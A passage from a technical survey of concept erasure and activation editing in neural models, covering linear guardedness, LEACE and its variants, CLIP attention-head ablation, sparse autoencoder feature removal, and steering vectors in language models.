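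INLP's many rounds may be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed a single direction, the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed fewer of the similarities between other words.

### Linear guardedness

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why removing one direction can be enough. Let X be an embedding and Z its concept label. A linear predictor computes b + WX. The embeddings *linearly guard* Z if, for every convex loss function, no choice of W and b gives a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. Logistic regression, for example, could then do no better than always predicting the labels' overall frequencies.

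Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear predictor of the concept can't beat a constant prediction exactly when every concept group has the same mean embedding. By Jensen's inequality, the average convex loss within a group is at least the loss of the average prediction, which is b + Wμ if the group's mean is μ. If all groups share the same μ, this average prediction is the same for every group, so the predictor can't beat a constant. Conversely, if the means differ, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the best constant prediction is not zero, and small weights along the difference between the means reduce the loss.

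Equal means are in turn equivalent to zero covariance. For coordinate i of the embedding and an indicator Zⱼ that equals 1 for group j,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z = j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\bigr)$$

The left side is zero for every i and j only if every group mean equals the overall mean. An edit of the form r(x) = Px + b changes the covariance matrix Σ_XZ into PΣ_XZ, so it guards the concept exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. For a concept with two values, every column of Σ_XZ is a multiple of the difference between the two group means, so removing that one direction is enough to guard the concept.

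The guarantee covers expected loss but not accuracy. Suppose one group always has the value 0 on some coordinate, while two thirds of the other group have −1 and one third have 2. Both means are 0, so the coordinate guards the concept. Yet if the groups are equally common, a threshold at −0.5 classifies 83% of the examples correctly.

### The smallest edit that works

Many matrices P satisfy the condition. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the embeddings least on average. If δ is the difference between the two group means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, with Σ invertible, the formula for a two-valued concept simplifies to

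$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\;\delta$$

An ordinary projection also moves x along δ, but by a distance proportional to xᵀδ. LEACE uses xᵀΣ⁻¹δ instead, which gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons. Both erase the concept, but if δ = (1, 1) and the coordinates are independent with variances 4 and 1, the ordinary projection changes an embedding by a mean squared distance of 2.5, and LEACE by 1.6.

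Fitting LEACE requires concept labels for the embeddings, but not task labels. LEACE then applies the same formula to every embedding, so new inputs need no labels. TIE requires the background of each test image, either known or guessed.

Belrose and colleagues compared the damage from LEACE and INLP by erasing parts of speech, a concept with 18 values, from the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and a linear classifier could still predict parts of speech better than chance. The researchers also erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of larger language models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an eraser that ignores correlations between features. Erasing random directions had almost no effect.

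On a set of short biographies, LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting professions only from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also reduced the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a profession, from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the erased embeddings raised the difference again to 0.158, even though gender was linearly guarded. Equal average embeddings for men and women overall do not guarantee equal treatment within each profession.

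### Nonlinear predictors can recover the concept

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), the best-known criticism of projection, came before this theory. It examined the debiased word vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Gonen and Goldberg sorted the 1,000 words that had been most gendered before the edit into two clusters, without using labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier, trained on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000 others, recovered gender with 88.88% accuracy. After debiasing, "nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

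This result shows that Bolukbasi and colleagues removed only part of the linear information about gender, although it is often cited as a failure of linear erasure. They had removed one direction, computed from ten word pairs. The clustering method used to test their embeddings, k-means, draws a flat boundary between two clusters, so the male and female groups almost certainly still had different means.

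After 35 rounds of INLP had brought linear classifiers down to chance, a nonlinear network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues had expected this, since their method protects only against linear classifiers.

Nonlinear erasure aims to hide a concept from nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a sequence of small encoders to reduce a kernel-based measure of dependence between the embedding and the concept, which is zero only when the two are statistically independent. A suitable classifier could still recover the concept after earlier nonlinear methods, and they report that their method keeps more task accuracy than those methods at every level of erasure. It requires training, rather than a formula. *Fundamental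 Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) accepts some loss of useful information if the concept disappears completely. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can protect a concept against every nonlinear predictor without damaging the embedding, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

Recovering removed information with a nonlinear network is less of a problem for zero-shot classification than for privacy. CLIP's class scores are linear in the image embedding, so background information that only a nonlinear network can extract doesn't affect them. The risk is greater for an edit inside the network, because the later layers are nonlinear and can use such information.

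### Probes can pick up task features

INLP finds its directions by training probes, and a probe trained to predict the background may also use features of the bird. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the coordinates that encode the concept (here, the background) are enough to predict it perfectly. The proof assumes that every other coordinate encodes only the task (here, identifying the bird), and that the concept coordinates encode nothing about the task.

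A small invented example shows why the probe still goes wrong. The first coordinate represents background and the second bird type, with positive values for water and waterbirds. The photographs whose backgrounds are hardest to classify are a waterbird on water at (1, 0.5) and a landbird on land at (−1, −0.5). The mismatched photographs, a landbird on water at (3, −0.5) and a waterbird on land at (−3, 0.5), have stronger backgrounds. A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. Tilting its weights to (1, 0.5), scaled to length 1, increases the margin to 1.12. Training that maximises the margin therefore produces the tilted probe, which is 27 degrees off the background axis.

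Projecting out the tilted direction removes some of the bird information and mixes the rest with the background. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP can't undo this. Further rounds can keep shrinking the embedding until nothing is left.

The test used classifiers that didn't rely on the concept, so a good eraser should have left their accuracy unchanged. In one task, the classifier detected whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever task and concept were correlated, INLP eventually reduced this classifier to guessing, and accuracy on two sets of tweets fell below 60%.

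Stopping INLP early can also make a classifier more sensitive to the unwanted concept. On artificial text, Kumar and colleagues stopped INLP when task accuracy started to drop. Changing the unwanted concept in a sentence then shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before INLP.

LEACE avoids the repeated rounds and trains no probe. But the direction it removes is the difference between group means, which also includes class information when class and concept are correlated.

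### When class and concept are correlated

Suppose that a class score depends only on the bird and averages s₁ for waterbirds and s₀ for landbirds. Because waterbirds are more common on water, the average score is higher for photographs with water than for those with land. The difference is

$$\beta\,(s_1 - s_0), \qquad \beta = P(\text{waterbird} \mid \text{water}) - P(\text{waterbird} \mid \text{land})$$

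Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Because β is 0.84 in the Waterbirds training set, an erased score can meet this requirement only if it loses the class signal or also depends on the background, for example by giving waterbirds a lower score on water than on land.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general and measures the damage on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept is the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so β is 0.77.

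Their measure is AUROC, the probability that a random image with the condition scores higher than a random image without it. Chance is 0.5. TC-LEACE is their alternative, which equalises the tube and no-tube means separately within each class. These results use RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays:

| Measure | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
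| Collapsed lung, linear probe, images without tubes | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, predicted within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Some of the fall from 0.907 to 0.731 may be welcome. He and colleagues tested on X-rays in which tubes were still correlated with collapsed lungs, so the unedited probe could use a shortcut that might fail at another hospital. None of the images in the second row contains a tube, so the 0.078 that LEACE still loses there is damage to the disease signal itself. The small neural network loses little, so most of the information about the disease is still in the embedding, in a form that linear probes can't use.

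The last row shows that LEACE also leaves much of the tube information. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still often identify those with a tube. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this in 2020 and, in some experiments, trained each INLP probe on examples from a single class. TC-LEACE achieves something similar with a formula, but fitting it requires both class and concept labels. Here it also meant estimating a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 X-rays of patients with a tube but no collapsed lung.

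Even perfect nonlinear erasure wouldn't resolve the conflict between removing a concept and keeping information about the class. He et al. prove that if class and concept are correlated, an embedding that is independent of the concept overall but still informative about the class must contain information about the concept within at least one class.

### Preserving the covariance with the class

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, respond to the damage by adding a second condition. Their method, called SPLICE in their paper and SPLINCE in later ones, looks for the smallest edit that satisfies

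$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}$$

where Y is the class. The first condition is the same as for LEACE. The second keeps the covariance between embedding and class exactly as it was. A solution exists as long as the class and concept covariances don't share a direction, and fitting it requires both kinds of label.

A second theorem in the same paper limits what this can achieve. SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same direction and differ only in how they rearrange what remains. A linear classifier retrained without regularisation can undo the rearrangement, so it makes the same predictions with either method. On the X-rays, He and colleagues confirmed this, with retrained linear probes differing by at most 0.009 between the two.

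SPLINCE can therefore help only if the classifier stays fixed or if its training penalises large weights. Zero-shot CLIP has a fixed classifier, so it is a natural candidate, but Holstege and colleagues tested language models instead. They had Llama models continue sentences about people with various jobs and measured how strongly two properties of the job affected the choice between "he" and "she". One was the stereotype, as with "plumber", and the other was factual gender, as with "waitress". The figures show how much a one-unit increase in each property multiplied the odds of "he", so 1 means no effect:

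| Model | Property | No edit | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fact | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Fact | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

LEACE and SPLINCE both nearly eliminate the effect of the stereotype, and reverse it slightly. SPLINCE retains more of the factual effect than LEACE in all three models. In the two Llama 2 models it strengthens that effect by more than half, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve a model's behaviour.

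In two classification tasks, Holstege and colleagues retrained the last layer with regularisation and tested it on data without the correlation found in the training data. As that correlation grew stronger, SPLINCE beat LEACE in both average and worst-group accuracy. They acknowledge that no theory predicts when SPLINCE will do better and that it sometimes fails when applied to middle layers.

### How far a direction can tilt

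A two-dimensional case shows how accurate the removed direction has to be. Let the first coordinate of an embedding be a·wₛ and the second y·w_c. Here a is 1 for water and −1 for land, and y is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The numbers wₛ and w_c give the strength of the spurious and core features. The removed direction should be the first axis, but it tilts by an angle θ towards the second. Deleting it leaves one coordinate, at right angles to the removed direction:

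$$y\,w_c \cos\theta - a\,w_s \sin\theta$$

A classifier that goes by the sign of this coordinate is right for all four groups only if the first term is always larger than the second. Dividing by cos θ gives the condition

$$\tan\theta < \frac{w_c}{w_s}$$

With the numbers from the RoboShot example, wₛ = 0.7 and w_c = 0.3, the limit is 0.43, which is the 23 degrees found there. That example's tilt, with tan θ = 0.11, is well within it. A tilt with tan θ = 0.5, like that of the margin-maximising probe above, is too large:

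| Group | Embedding | Remaining coordinate, tan θ = 0.11 | Remaining coordinate, tan θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.222 | −0.045 |
| Waterbirds on land | (−0.7, 0.3) | 0.375 | 0.581 |
| Landbirds on water | (0.7, −0.3) | −0.375 | −0.581 |
| Landbirds on land | (−0.7, −0.3) | −0.222 | 0.045 |

With the larger tilt, the classifier gets both mismatched groups right and both matching groups wrong. Before the edit, a classifier that added the two coordinates would have made the opposite errors. In data like the Waterbirds training set, the edited classifier would misclassify about 95% of examples. If the direction leaned towards landbirds instead, as in the RoboShot example, the errors would fall on the mismatched groups, but the limit would be the same.

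Correlation in the fitting data also produces a tilt. Suppose the two classes are equally common and 95% of each has the matching background, so β is 0.9. Because most birds on water are waterbirds, the average photograph with water is at (0.7, 0.27), and the average photograph with land is at (−0.7, −0.27). The difference between these averages has tan θ = 0.27/0.7 = 0.39, just under the limit.

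The signs therefore stay correct, but only barely for waterbirds on water, whose remaining coordinate is 0.028, compared with 0.532 for waterbirds on land. In general, apart from the factor cos θ, the class signal is multiplied by 1 − β in the matching groups and by 1 + β in the mismatched groups. He et al. derive the same two factors for class scores with Gaussian noise. If the classes are two standard deviations apart, the AUROC between waterbirds on water and landbirds on land falls from 0.92 to 0.56 after the direction is removed.

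SPLINCE can't correct the tilt here, because in two dimensions every eraser of this direction leaves the same coordinate and can only rescale it. To restore the original covariance with the class, SPLINCE stretches that coordinate until the bird component is 0.16 for waterbirds on water and 3.0 for waterbirds on land. The average over all waterbirds is still 0.3, but half of it now comes from the 5% of waterbirds photographed on land.

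Comparing backgrounds within one class removes the tilt. The difference between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land is (1.4, 0), which lies along the background axis. TC-LEACE uses this kind of comparison. Text prompts can also provide it if they pair every class with every background equally often, as PRISM's do.

### Linear, separable and stable concepts

Removing a direction fully deletes a concept only if the concept is encoded linearly. He and colleagues tested this on CLIP and three other image encoders, using 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA. After LEACE, a linear classifier recovered the erased attribute from new photographs with an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, while a small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903. These embeddings therefore contain a lot of attribute information that no linear eraser can remove. In the Llama experiments, however,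 a linear edit before the output layer almost eliminated the effect of stereotypes. Both results are possible because a concept can be encoded nonlinearly as a whole and still influence a particular classifier only through its linear part.

The concept also has to be separable from the class. Most of the CelebA pairs were only weakly correlated, and for those LEACE reduced the performance of linear probes only slightly. For the most strongly correlated third, comparisons between photographs that differed in both attributes contributed an average AUROC loss of 0.031 to 0.039 by themselves. TC-LEACE recovered about two thirds of this, although its advantage across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the X-rays it recovered about three quarters of the total loss, so tubes and collapsed lungs seem largely separable in that encoder. Akbari and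 colleagues found that erasure preserved more task information in more capable language models, whose representations separated concepts better. Deletion may therefore remove less task information as models improve, at least for text.

Finally, the direction has to stay the same after the shift. The two-dimensional case shows that this can fail even when birds and backgrounds look the same as before. With β = 0.9 in the fitting data, the remaining coordinate is proportional to y − 0.9a, and its average is the same for both backgrounds. If each bird is equally common on both backgrounds in later photographs, the averages differ again, and a threshold on the coordinate identifies the background of three photographs in four. Linear guardedness is guaranteed only for the mixture of groups in the fitting data, but the edit was supposed to handle a change in that mixture.

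A change in image quality can also make the edit fail, even if neither axis moves. If dark photographs reduce w_c from 0.3 to 0.05, the limit on tan θ falls to 0.07, and the tilt of 0.11 that was harmless before now causes errors.

The evidence on real data is mixed. SPLINCE's better results on uncorrelated test data suggest that an eraser fitted to correlated data can remain useful when the correlation disappears. PRISM's gains on photographs suggest that directions can carry over from text to images. But He and colleagues' linear classifiers did slightly better than chance on new CelebA photographs from the same source, so the guarantee was only approximate even without a shift. Their X-rays all came from one hospital in New Zealand, and another hospital could differ in how often it uses chest tubes and in how the tubes look.

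## Editing activations inside the network

Most of the edits described so far change a model's final embedding. By that stage, the network may already have used the unwanted attribute to compute something else, and the edit doesn't undo that.

Suppose the image is again a landbird over water, where the first axis represents water and the second is positive for landbirds and negative for waterbirds. An early layer produces a water component of 0.7, the bird adds 0.3 on the second axis, and a later layer responds to the water component by adding −0.4 on the second axis. The embedding is then (0.7, −0.1). Deleting the water component from this embedding leaves (0, −0.1), so the prediction is still waterbird. If the water component is deleted before the later layer runs, that layer doesn't add −0.4, so the embedding is (0, 0.3) and the prediction changes to landbird.

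An earlier edit is also harder to control, because it passes through nonlinear layers that can make its effect differ from one input to the next. When the edit is made at the output instead, a dot product gives the exact change in a class score.

### How a transformer adds up its output

The methods in this section all apply to transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch, plus one extra vector, the class token, which becomes the image embedding. A language model keeps a vector for each token of text. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the existing vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

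An attention block's output is itself a sum over several heads, each with its own weights. Leaving aside a normalization step, CLIP's image embedding is therefore

$$u = P\Bigl(z_0 + \sum_{l,h} a_{l,h} + \sum_l m_l\Bigr)$$

where z₀ is the initial class token, a_{l,h} the output of head h in layer l, m_l the output of that layer's MLP, and P the final linear map. Each term contributes directly to the embedding. It can also contribute indirectly, because later layers take the running sum as their input.

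### Switching off attention heads in CLIP

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this sum to find the heads that encode the background. They first tested which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over many images (mean ablation). Replacing all the MLP terms lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by only one to three points. Only the last four attention layers had a large direct effect, and in ViT-L/14 these layers have 64 heads.

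The TextSpan algorithm describes each of CLIP's attention heads in words. It uses CLIP's text encoder to turn 3,498 image descriptions from ChatGPT into directions. For a given head, it picks the description whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output across images, removes that direction from the output, and repeats. One head's top descriptions were all places, such as Seoul and the Arizona desert. Other heads specialised in colours, shapes or the number of objects, and some had no clear theme.

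For Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues read these descriptions, marked the location heads by hand and mean-ablated their direct contributions. Somebody had to know that location was the spurious attribute, but choosing the heads took no labelled Waterbirds images. The control was to ablate ten random heads, keeping the best result of five attempts. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with overall accuracy in brackets where they report it:

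| Encoder | No edit | Random heads | Location heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 (76.7) | 52.3 | 57.5 (83.8) |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 (73.1) | 57.7 | 72.9 (84.2) |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 (77.0) | 37.0 | 43.3 (84.1) |

People usually cite the 25-point gain for ViT-L/14. The other two encoders gained 12 and 6 points, and for ViT-B/16 the random heads account for more than half of the improvement. However, the control result is the best of five attempts, which favours the control, so the location heads probably matter more than this comparison suggests.

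With ViT-L/14, accuracy for landbirds on water rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, and accuracy for the groups with matching backgrounds hardly changed. With ViT-H/14, accuracy for landbirds on water rose from 71.0% to 87.9%, but accuracy for waterbirds on water, which had benefited from the background cue, fell from 69.8% to 62.3%.

This edit changes only the direct contributions, so later layers still receive the original head outputs and the problem in the example above remains. Unlike a projection of the final embedding, the edit depends on which head produced a component. If a location head and an animal head both contribute along the same direction, ablation can remove the location head's contribution and keep the animal head's.

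### Choosing the heads automatically

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debiasing CLIP* that reading head descriptions is laborious and often inconclusive. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), uses only images in which the background is typical of the other class of bird. For each image, it finds the head that most influences the score difference between the two classes. LTC labels a head spurious if it dominates mainly when CLIP is wrong, and a class head if it dominates mainly when CLIP is right.

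LTC mean-ablates the spurious heads. It also strengthens the class heads with RoboShot's additions along directions for genuine differences between the birds. Like the hand-labelled version, it changes only the final sum. These are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, with averages in brackets:

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.7 (72.1) | 44.5 (72.3) | 50.3 (69.5) |
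| TextSpan, heads chosen by hand | 62.3 (76.7) | 61.8 (78.5) | 58.7 (71.5) |
| Calibrated projection | 68.1 (73.3) | 73.3 (78.6) | 18.1 (41.9) |
| RoboShot | 57.5 (63.0) | 70.5 (79.0) | 60.7 (71.6) |
| LTC, ablation only | 62.5 (75.6) | 51.8 (75.0) | 60.5 (72.1) |
| LTC, strengthening only | 67.3 (73.9) | 72.9 (83.0) | 69.7 (75.0) |
| LTC | 73.3 (74.6) | 74.6 (84.1) | 71.3 (74.9) |

In this rerun, TextSpan reaches 61.8% with ViT-L/14, 11 points below the original result. The prompts may explain part of the gap, since the zero-shot results also differ. A different person may also have chosen different heads.

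Most of LTC's gain comes from strengthening the class heads rather than from ablation. The gain depends heavily on where LTC does this. When Yeo and colleagues applied RoboShot's additions to the whole embedding, without its subtractions, worst-group accuracy was between 42.8% and 45.6%, no better overall than zero-shot classification. Applying both LTC steps to random heads gave even lower accuracy, 15.2% for ViT-L/14. With that encoder, however, the full method beats the calibrated projection by only 1.3 points, and computing the projection requires no labelled images.

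LTC needs class and background labels to find the heads. Yeo and colleagues say they take these labels from a validation set, but the sizes they list (4,795 images, 240 of them with mismatched backgrounds) are those of the Waterbirds training set. When they used CLIP to predict the group labels instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 61.8% for ViT-B/16 but rose slightly for the two larger encoders.

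The gains almost disappear on natural photographs. CounterAnimal contains photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. Using the spurious heads found on Waterbirds, LTC improved accuracy on the unusual photographs by 0.2 to 1.1 points. TextSpan, RoboShot and the calibrated projection all lowered it. Waterbirds was made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, which may produce a bias that is unusually easy to locate in a few heads.

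### What a sparse autoencoder does

A single head can still carry several concepts, and so can a single coordinate of an activation, often called a neuron. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation x from a large set of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each direction vᵢ has length 1 and is called a feature. The activation fᵢ(x) measures how strongly the feature is present. The term b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero. Training requires no labels, but people have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

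Switching off feature i means subtracting fᵢ(x)vᵢ from the activation and leaving everything else, including the error term, unchanged. An ordinary projection instead subtracts (xᵀvᵢ)vᵢ, which can differ considerably because the features overlap. If feature i is inactive, switching it off changes nothing, but a projection still removes any other features' components along vᵢ.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

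In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) edited activations to correct a classifier without any examples that separate the class from the spurious attribute. They tested their method, Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), on a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses using their professional biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

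The concept erasers in the previous section can't handle this case because deleting the direction that separates men from women would also delete the one that separates professors from nurses. SHIFT relies on a person to tell gender and profession apart.

The classifier is a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. SHIFT first looks for the features that affect its predictions. Switching off each feature in turn would be slow, so the method estimates the effect on the loss L from the gradient:

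$$\Delta L \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}$$

(Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten points between fᵢ and zero, which is more accurate.) This left 67 features. For each one, the researchers read the texts that activated it most and looked at the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including those that promote language associated with women, and switched them off. An optional final step trains the edited classifier further on the same biased data.

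They measured the results on biographies in which men and women were equally common in both professions. The gender column shows how often the prediction matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal:

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
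| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Switching off the features accounts for most of the improvement. Retraining adds another 13 points in the worst group, even though gender still predicts profession perfectly in the data. This is presumably because the classifier can no longer rely on the features that encoded gender. The result is within 3 points of a classifier trained on balanced data.

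Choosing features by hand also beat choosing those that contributed most to predicting gender, at least in the worst group. This may be because some features help predict both gender and profession, and only a person would keep them. The same procedure failed with neurons because the researchers could make sense of almost none of them.

This result comes from one task on a model with 70 million parameters. A larger model would need its own autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train, and the error term already accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in this small one. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that anything the autoencoders miss stays uninterpretable. Inspecting features therefore won't reveal any unwanted signal in the error term.

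### Sparse features in CLIP

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. To measure how well each feature could steer the model, they fixed its activation at a high value and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. In the deeper layers, 10 to 15% of features had a clear effect. In a sample of a quarter of the features in layer 11, steering could promote about 550 of the words, compared with about 50 for the same share of neurons.

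Suppressing selected features improved performance on Waterbirds, on CelebA and against typographic attacks, in which writing "tiger" across a photograph of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. The edits worked best in the middle layers. This is some of the better evidence for editing before the output, although the middle layers might have worked best because their features are cleaner.

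Two other papers make the advantage less clear. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses the same encoder and a trained linear probe, but replaces the autoencoder with cross-layer transcoders, which learn sparse features that can write to several later layers at once. Removing background features raised accuracy on waterbirds on land by 23%, compared with 5% for a sparse autoencoder. The paper reports results only for the two groups photographed on land, so it doesn't show how the edit affected accuracy on landbirds on water.

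*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports a similar gain on Waterbirds, 22.6% in the worst group, from editing only the final embedding. The method splits the embedding into 50 concepts and rebuilds it without the background ones. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they provide no evidence that a gain of this size requires editing CLIP's internal activations.

### Steering vectors

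Steering adds a direction instead of removing one, and most of the research on it concerns language models. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested a common recipe called contrastive activation addition. It starts with questions that have two possible answers, one of which shows the target behaviour, such as flattering the user. For each question x, the model processes the text once with the matching answer y₊ and once with the other answer y₋. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations a at the answer token in a chosen layer:

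$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \bigl[a(x, y_+) - a(x, y_-)\bigr]$$

When the model runs on a new prompt, the edit changes the activation h at the last token to h + αv. The strength α can be negative, to suppress the behaviour.

A steering vector's effect on the scores can vary in size and even in sign among images with the same background, whereas TIE's shift of the final embedding changes all their scores equally.

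Tan and colleagues measured this variation on 40 datasets, mostly about personality and behaviour, with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. At seven strengths α between −1.5 and 1.5, they measured how much higher the model scored the answer showing the target behaviour than the other answer. They then fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope the steerability. If the difference rises steadily from −1 at α = −1 to 3 at α = 1, steerability is 2. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the target behaviour.

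Steerability varied widely between inputs in every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs had a negative slope. An average can hide this. For example, if half of the inputs have a slope of 3 and the other half have a slope of −1, the mean is 1.

Part of the variation came from irrelevant details of the format. Some behaviours were easier to steer when the matching answer was labelled "A", others when it was labelled "B", and "Yes" and "No" had similar effects. The researchers had balanced these labels in the training data, so balancing alone doesn't prevent the problem. Much of the variation remained unexplained.

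### Steering after the prompt changes

Tan and colleagues tested steering under distribution shift by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either to the user's message or to the system prompt, which sets the model's general instructions. They then used a vector computed with one kind of prompt to steer the model under another.

Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work on the new ones too, but less well on average, particularly with Qwen. For several behaviours they were brittle. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

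*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis posted online in 2026, looks for properties of the activations that predict which behaviours are steerable. It uses the same recipe with Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of these behaviour datasets.

Braun found that steering was more reliable when directional agreement was higher. Directional agreement is the cosine similarity between the individual activation differences and their average, which is used as the steering vector. Suppose the differences are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the steering vector describes neither of them well.

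The other predictor is how far apart the activations for matching and non-matching answers are along the steering vector, relative to their spread. Steering was also more reliable when this separation was larger. Both predictors are computed from the training activations, so one can check them before steering.

Braun also computed vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Rewriting the training prompts is therefore unlikely to fix a behaviour that steers badly. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, but it agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the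 model.

### Detecting and repairing binding errors

A steering vector is normally the same for every input. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) choose a different vector for each input and apply it only when they suspect an error. In their task, each prompt contains several nouns paired with action words, followed by distracting text and a question about which action word was paired with one of the nouns. The pairs are random, so the model can't answer from general knowledge.

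The detector is a linear probe trained with labels to read the correct action from the residual stream. The prompt contains eight pairs, so a random guess among the listed actions would be right 12.5% of the time. On questions the model got wrong, the probe's accuracy was on average 19.6 percentage points above this figure, across the 14 models that made enough errors to measure. So the activations sometimes contained the correct answer even when the model didn't give it.

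A probe could get some answers right just by picking the most recent action in the list. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. The probe's answer changed with the question in 15 of 16 models.

Comparing the probe's answer with the model's gives a score for detecting errors. If the two agree, the score is the probe's confidence, and if they disagree, it is minus that confidence. Over 16 models, this score's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence. It was 0.025 higher than that of another simple measure, the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, but the confidence interval for this difference includes zero. A user who only wants to detect errors may therefore not need the probe.

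The repair uses the same probe. Let e be the model's answer, ĉ the probe's answer, and μ the average activation for each answer in the training data. The edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e \rVert}$$

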